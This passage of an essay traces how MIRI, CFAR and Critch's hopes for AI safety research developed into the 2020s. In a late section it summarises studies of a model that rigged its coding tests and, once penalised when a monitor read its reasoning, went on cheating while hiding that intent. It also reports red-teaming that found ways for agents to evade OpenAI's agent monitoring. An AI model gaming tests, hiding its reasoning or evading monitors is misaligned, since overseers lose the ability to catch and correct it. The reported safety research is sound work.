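AIRCS was a quicker way to meet people than the summer programme. Each workshop lasted five days and combined rationality training with material on AI safety. AIRCS was for computer scientists, whereas the summer programme mainly attracted mathematicians. MIRI covered the direct costs and lent some of its researchers because it wanted to hire from the workshops. MIRI (2019) reported eight workshops that year and planned ten for 2020. It credited its workshops with "a good number of new hires" at MIRI and other AI safety organisations but gave no figure, so outsiders could not tell what share of the participants went on to do research.

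MIRI also helped people to learn without coming to California. It covered basic expenses for local research groups, called MIRIx groups, and in 2019 MIRI researcher Abram Demski posted the *Alignment Research Field Guide* for them. The guide compares the alignment problem to an iron cube one metre on each side. Lifting the cube would take about 150 people, but only about ten can fit around it. MIRI did not want its own size to limit how many people could work on alignment, so the guide encouraged people to work on the problem without joining MIRI, whereas Critch had wanted MIRI to grow.

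The guide advises researchers to ask "What are my questions in this field?" instead of looking up the open ones. To find problems that nobody has posed, a group should start by listing whatever confuses its members. If nobody can think of anything, they should conclude that they know how to solve the whole problem, and explain the solution in detail until they get stuck.

The guide is more cautious about breaker mode. It recommends that in any conversation one person try to convey an idea while another tries to understand it. The listener should first help uncover the intuition behind the idea, even if the idea has a fatal flaw, and start looking for ways to make it fail only once the proposal is clear. Critch had described breaker mode as an immediate reaction to a safety solution, but the researchers at MIRI had found that early criticism makes it harder to think. The guide also recommends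 adding new members one or two at a time, since a large influx makes it harder to preserve a group's culture, though this would have been difficult in a field growing as fast as Critch expected.

The organiser of a Paris meetup wrote that he had arrived at a similar approach by accident. His guests were bright but couldn't follow a session on a machine learning paper, so he asked them a question from his own interview for the summer programme: what would they do if they were the last alignment researcher on Earth and could not persuade anyone else to join them? A teenager who had competed in informatics olympiads picked up a marker and began working out the probabilities, and the discussion became the organiser's most interesting of 2019. This is only one enthusiastic report, but it suggests that MIRI's interviewers were selecting for people who could come up with their own plans.

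### A larger and more private MIRI

MIRI spent $1.73 million in 2016 and around $6 million in 2019. At the end of 2017, after a year of higher staff turnover, it set out to hire about ten research staff in two years. It now had the money to grow quickly "if we can find suitable hires". By December 2019 it had added eight people, and a ninth, due to start in February, would bring the research team to 20, more than the 13 to 17 at which MIRI had once planned to stop.

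MIRI's staff grew as much as Critch had asked, but MIRI wanted most of the new staff to be software engineers who could implement experiments. It looked mainly for programming ability and "value alignment", and it could hire faster because it no longer depended only on pure researchers who could work independently. This meant that not everyone on a team of 20 would be looking for neglected problems.

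People also disagreed about whether MIRI's research deserved to grow. Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, explained his doubts in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). This work is the part of agent foundations that seeks a theory of ideal reasoning, including how to reason about unproved mathematics and about what would have happened if an agent had chosen differently. Dewey thought such a theory was fairly unlikely to apply to the AI systems people eventually build. He noted that few AI researchers advocated the work, and he saw more promise in training AI systems to reason as humans do. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, still ranked highly reliable agent design among the most controversial approaches to AI safety.

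MIRI's answer was that the theory could be useful even if no AI ever ran on it. Developers who are less confused about reasoning should be better at predicting, noticing and fixing problems in whatever they build. AlphaGo's designers at DeepMind, for example, understood how the Go program searched through moves and how they had trained it, but not the reasoning that its neural networks had learned. Hubinger's arrow-seeking model is dangerous because its developers likewise don't understand the reasoning it has learned.

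The answer is plausible, but it makes MIRI's progress hard to measure, because outsiders can't easily tell whether its researchers have become less confused. Open Philanthropy still had reservations in 2017 but gave MIRI a three-year grant of $1.25 million a year. Krakovna offered one reason to fund research despite such doubts, arguing that MIRI's work rested on a combination of assumptions no other group was exploring and so was worth having in the field's portfolio.

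In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep new results private unless it specifically decided to release them, which made its progress even harder to judge. Soares feared that some insights might help others build more powerful AI sooner, and he wanted researchers to be able to follow an idea without first asking whether it was safe to publish.

The reasons for the policy were serious, but it worked against Critch's plan. People learn a way of thinking partly by watching others try ideas and abandon them, and most of that now happened in private. Hubinger and Demski still published many of their ideas, and participants in the 2019 summer programme wrote up theirs at a writing day MIRI held towards the end. Otherwise, an outsider who wanted to learn MIRI's method had to attend a workshop or get a job there.

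At the end of 2019, Soares reported that progress had been slower than he expected, though he felt a little less confused every week. As an example, he described realising that order theory, a branch of mathematics, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. He didn't name the problems.

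## What became of the method after 2020

In December 2020 MIRI's leaders turned away from the private research they had begun in 2017. In *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. They had wanted new foundations for AI that did not rely on gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments behind modern machine learning. Soares didn't know whether the theory was wrong, the problem was too hard or the team had gone about it badly, but he was sure the work was too slow, given how soon he thought very capable AI might arrive.

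MIRI received about $6.4 million in 2020, and its team was at its largest that year. It didn't need a fundraiser that winter or for the next four winters. Critch had promised more hires if MIRI could stay funded. MIRI got both the funding and the hires but still didn't make the progress it wanted.

MIRI's leaders looked for the flaw in their own plan and dropped it when they lost confidence, which was a good example of breaker mode. But they had kept most of the work private, so outsiders could not point out mistakes in time to correct them and can't learn much from the failure now.

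Some agent foundations research continued in public. The usual model of an agent assumes a fixed boundary between the agent and its environment. In his work on Cartesian frames, Garrabrant treated that boundary as something to derive. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel worked on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning that drops earlier theories' assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses the reasoner is considering.

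### MIRI turns to politics

In January 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably come before research. MIRI thought it very unlikely that the field could solve alignment in time to prevent human extinction. GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and the median estimate in a poll of its researchers was nine years until AI with roughly human-level general abilities. Politicians and the public had also taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. MIRI therefore wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI or, failing that, to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects later.

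One staff member dissented in the announcement, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best and that it should do more technical work to support safety standards. A reader was harsher, predicting that MIRI would have little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research.

The Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI had considered giving the team a new focus or sponsoring it as an independent group, but decided to part ways. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote that he had been out of a job for over a month and that the decision process had taken up much of his research time that year.

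Readers asked why an organisation that wanted a pause would drop research that a pause would give people time to do. MIRI replied that its leaders had too little hope in agent foundations in particular, although they were glad somebody was doing it. Another reader had drafted an open letter against the decision, but changed his mind after talking to the team. He thought the researchers would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work.

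MIRI is now mainly a campaigning and policy organisation. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller about the danger of superintelligence. That year MIRI had a communications team of about seven people and a governance team that had drafted an international agreement to halt the race to build superintelligence, and it still did "a small amount" of technical alignment research (MIRI 2025). It expected to spend $7.1 million in 2025, about four times as much as in 2016.

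MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser brought in $3.4 million against a target of $6 million. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported a further $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder behind Open Philanthropy, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. Together these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. MIRI also went back to training newcomers, though in a different subject. Its governance researchers planned an eight-week fellowship for early 2026, with a stipend of $1,200 a week.

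### CFAR without the recruiting

CFAR stopped running its regular workshops in 2020, by which time about 1,900 guests had attended its longer programmes. In December 2025 its executive director, Anna Salamon, explained what had gone wrong, and much of her explanation concerned AI safety. She had been frightened about AI all the time, and at workshops she paid most attention to people who might do good safety research, which partly meant people who thought "in MIRI-ish ways". She was too tired to take much interest in skills that CFAR lacked. Most of CFAR's donations came from people worried about AI, who gave because it recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help in some other way.

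The lawyer who objected to CFAR's change of focus in 2016 had feared something like this. It was also a poor way to teach breaker mode. Salamon now thinks that she and her colleagues claimed too much authority over how other people should think, and that some participants came expecting to be told what to do. She compares this to chess, where someone who plays a friend's recommended moves learns less than someone who plays their own and sees how the opponent punishes them.

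CFAR now calls itself *A* Center for Applied Rationality, to avoid implying it is the only one. It scheduled pilot workshops for November 2025 in California and January 2026 near Austin, Texas. Each was to last four and a half days and take about 25 participants, who would pay $2,000 to $5,000 depending on income. About two-thirds of the material came from the old workshops. CFAR no longer aims to recruit people for AI safety, and Salamon said she would rather close the organisation than return to the old approach. CFAR fell short of its fundraising goal but announced another workshop for 30 September to 4 October 2026.

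Some former colleagues were wary, including Duncan Sabien, once CFAR's curriculum director. He said he would discourage his friends and family from attending, because some staff had put their own agendas before participants' interests. He estimated that this had not been a problem for at least 95% of participants. He gave no details, so his warning is hard to assess. Salamon thought the November workshop had avoided the old problems, but her evidence was mostly her own impressions and the exit surveys.

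### What Critch came to think

By 2020 Critch was a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. That May, he and AI researcher David Krueger published *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, which explains how 29 research directions bear on existential risk. It also introduces "prepotence", which CHAI (2020) described as weaker than superintelligence and likely to arrive sooner, but still enough to threaten humanity's existence.

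Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (November 2020) rated ten research areas on several measures, each out of ten, with scores he called "entirely subjective". Agent foundations got only 3 for helpfulness because its results could also do harm. A better understanding of decisions might, for example, help advertisers control public opinion. But it got 8 for educational value, the highest of the ten areas, because it "does the best job of questioning potentially faulty assumptions". He had admired something close to this about MIRI in 2015. He now recommended agent foundations more as an education than as a direct contribution to safety.

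He illustrated its value with arithmetic. Suppose people carry out an AI-related operation a million times, and each operation could cause a catastrophe. To be even 55% sure that all the operations are safe, they must be about 99.99994% sure of each one, since 0.9999994 multiplied by itself a million times is about 0.55. A small mistake about how agents make decisions could therefore matter a lot.

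Critch estimated that about half of the world's progress in agent foundations happened at MIRI, and he saw little growth in universities. The field was very small, and MIRI gave up a large part of it when it parted with its agent foundations team in 2024.

By 2020, Critch's main worry was that alignment research usually dealt with one person and one AI system, while society would contain many of both. He gave his highest scores for helpfulness, 8 out of 10, to interpretability and to accountability in machine learning. He wanted researchers to anticipate what the public would demand of AI companies and to show early that it could be done. A company can easily dismiss a demand as impossible if the necessary methods are ten years away, but not if somebody has already published them.

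Critch (2024) went further in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, arguing that no technical field, including alignment, is certain to help humanity, because the outcome depends on who uses the results. For instance, an AI that obeys its user will help a reckless user build something dangerous. One can object that obedient AI is still much safer than AI nobody controls, so research on obedience helps on balance. Still, Critch was following his own 2015 advice by asking how the solution that most of the field was working towards could fail.

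His concerns have since moved further from MIRI's. In *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, Critch (2026) argued that some activists increase the danger by encouraging powerful groups to see each other as enemies. His public example was Yudkowsky, who had told the US Secretary of War that AI company leaders would discard him "like used toilet paper" if they could. A commenter replied that someone who already has an enemy may be better off knowing it. Critch agreed that such warnings can help but thought Yudkowsky was stirring up hostility towards both sides.

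### The five-year forecast

In his full essay, Critch predicted that some newcomers would probably start finding new problems within five years, by December 2020. The first serious candidate was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which appeared six months after the essay, in 2016. In it, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley described five ways a machine learning system could cause accidents.

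"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a cleaning robot as an example. The robot might knock over a vase because going around it is slower, which is a negative side effect. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might cover its cameras, which is reward hacking. It can't ask its owner about every object, so it needs another way to learn that a sweet wrapper is rubbish and a phone is not. This is the problem of scalable oversight. A robot that experiments with its mop shouldn't try it on an electrical socket, and one that learned to clean offices may be dangerous in a factory.

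Few of these problems were new. Soares and Fallenstein had warned of reward hacking in 2014, researchers at FHI had written about limiting an AI's impact on the world, and machine learning had a literature on safe exploration and on systems facing unfamiliar conditions. Scalable oversight was probably the newest of the five, but co-author Paul Christiano had already been writing about it and had worked with MIRI before Critch joined.

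The paper's main achievement was turning these worries into problems that ordinary machine learning researchers could work on with existing systems. Critch had asked for people who formulate neglected problems, and in that sense he got them far sooner than he expected. If he meant people who identify dangers nobody had noticed, the best example is probably "Risks from Learned Optimization", though even that paper developed an older worry. It also came from MIRI's own summer programme, so it is weak evidence of what the rest of the field would have found without MIRI.

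Two of the 2016 authors, Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman, joined Nicholas Carlini and Dan Hendrycks in writing another list, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). It appeared some months after Critch's deadline, and it too drew on areas already familiar to AI safety or machine learning researchers. Hendrycks later explained that they wrote it for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk.

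In 2020, Critch estimated how neglected each of ten research areas had been in 2015 and how neglected it was now. By his estimates, all ten had become less neglected, and the average score fell from 6.5 to 4.6. Agent foundations, MIRI's area, fell only from 9 to 8 and remained the most neglected. These scores measure attention, though, and an area can attract many researchers without any of them noticing a new problem.

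### Breaker mode at the AI companies

By 2025 some of the clearest examples of breaker mode came from inside the AI companies. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) tested an obvious safeguard at OpenAI. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a second model can read it and report any plan to cheat. This monitor caught a model that was rigging the tests on its programming tasks instead of solving the tasks. The researchers then penalised the model in training whenever the monitor caught it. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote down that it meant to.

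Soares and Fallenstein had made almost the same objection in 2014, when they argued that punishing an agent for seizing its reward would teach it to deceive. They had no working example, but the OpenAI team demonstrated the problem in a model. The company researchers had found a flaw in a proposed solution and shown others why it mattered.

Outsiders now also test such safeguards. In 2026 two researchers from Redwood Research and the evaluation group METR spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents, and found several ways for an agent to avoid it. METR published the results that October in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. When the researchers began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all. It now monitors every such run for its most capable models.

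Coral, the security expert in Yudkowsky's dialogues, thought an outside adviser could do little for a project whose leaders lacked the right mindset. In this case, two outsiders changed a large company's practice in a few months. But OpenAI had invited them in, and closing the gaps they found is what the dialogues call ordinary paranoia, which does not remove the need to catch a misbehaving agent.

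METR came closer to deep security in its October 2026 review of a risk report by Anthropic, another AI company. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that this was true, but it examined the basis for the claim and concluded that the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That is an uncomfortable assumption to rely on because Anthropic is trying to make its models more capable. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

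METR could do this only because Anthropic showed it examples withheld from the public version. These examples made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared, a judgement other critics cannot check. METR also wasn't confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

None of this depended on a larger MIRI, though MIRI contributed a little. It helped set up a shared office for Redwood and other safety groups, and it often referred applicants to Redwood when they did not suit its own unusual research.

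### A bigger field and its easy problems

Salamon recalls that the equivalent of perhaps five full-time people worked on AI risk in 2008. Critch counted fewer than a dozen full-time researchers in 2015. Stephen McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that about 600 people were doing technical work on AI safety and another 500 were doing governance and other non-technical work. Even if he was off by several hundred, MIRI could not have trained most of these people at any size it ever considered.

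Other organisations took over the training. The largest is probably MATS, a programme of about ten weeks in which each newcomer does research under an experienced mentor. It began in the winter of 2021–22 with Hubinger, a graduate of MIRI's summer programme, as its mentor. MATS planned to take 120 fellows and about 100 mentors for summer 2026, whereas the last MIRI summer programmes had around two dozen participants.

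MATS says that about 80% of those who finished before 2025 still work on AI safety, based on the alumni whose online profiles it could find. An earlier survey gave a similar result, but it was voluntary, and alumni who had left the field had less reason to reply. MATS also selects people who already want such careers, so some would have entered the field without it. Having a job in AI safety also does not show that a person looks for flaws. Iliad, which is smaller than MATS, supports work on agent foundations and has organised conferences on the mathematics of alignment since 2024.

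John Wentworth, an independent researcher who has mentored for MATS, thinks much of this growth went wrong. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compared the field to a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He argued that newcomers find the central problems discouraging, so they drift to ones where they can make progress. Their results then attract money and more newcomers to the same kind of work. He wanted the field to recruit people with much stronger technical skills, roughly those of a postdoctoral physicist.

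That January, MIRI had similarly complained that most alignment research avoided the core difficulties or assumed them away. But Wentworth's case depends on his view of which problems are central. Researchers who study current models often think that a theory without experiments can go wrong for years before anyone notices, and MIRI's experience after 2017 supports them. They also often think that current models are the best available evidence about more powerful ones. The study of hidden cheating supports this view, since it used an existing model to demonstrate a danger that MIRI had only been able to argue for. Wentworth could answer that such experiments show that the problem is real without bringing anyone closer to solving it.

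Wentworth's argument resembles Critch's worry about grants, but the cause is different. Critch was thinking of established academics with their own research plans, most of whom never entered the field. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Krueger said that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". The newcomers Wentworth describes usually enter the field because they are worried about AI, and only then settle on easier problems. Donors may still fund the wrong research, but screening out people with existing research plans would not prevent it.

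Critch's 2020 scores only weakly support either complaint. He rated making AI robust in changing conditions and teaching it people's preferences 1 out of 10 for helpfulness, and noted that companies have strong commercial reasons to work on robustness anyway. He rated systems of several learning agents 2. The neglect scores of these three areas, which he thought least helpful, fell by an average of 2.3 points between 2015 and 2020, compared with 2 points for the five areas he thought most helpful. If the new money and people had mostly gone to unhelpful work, the gap should have been much wider.
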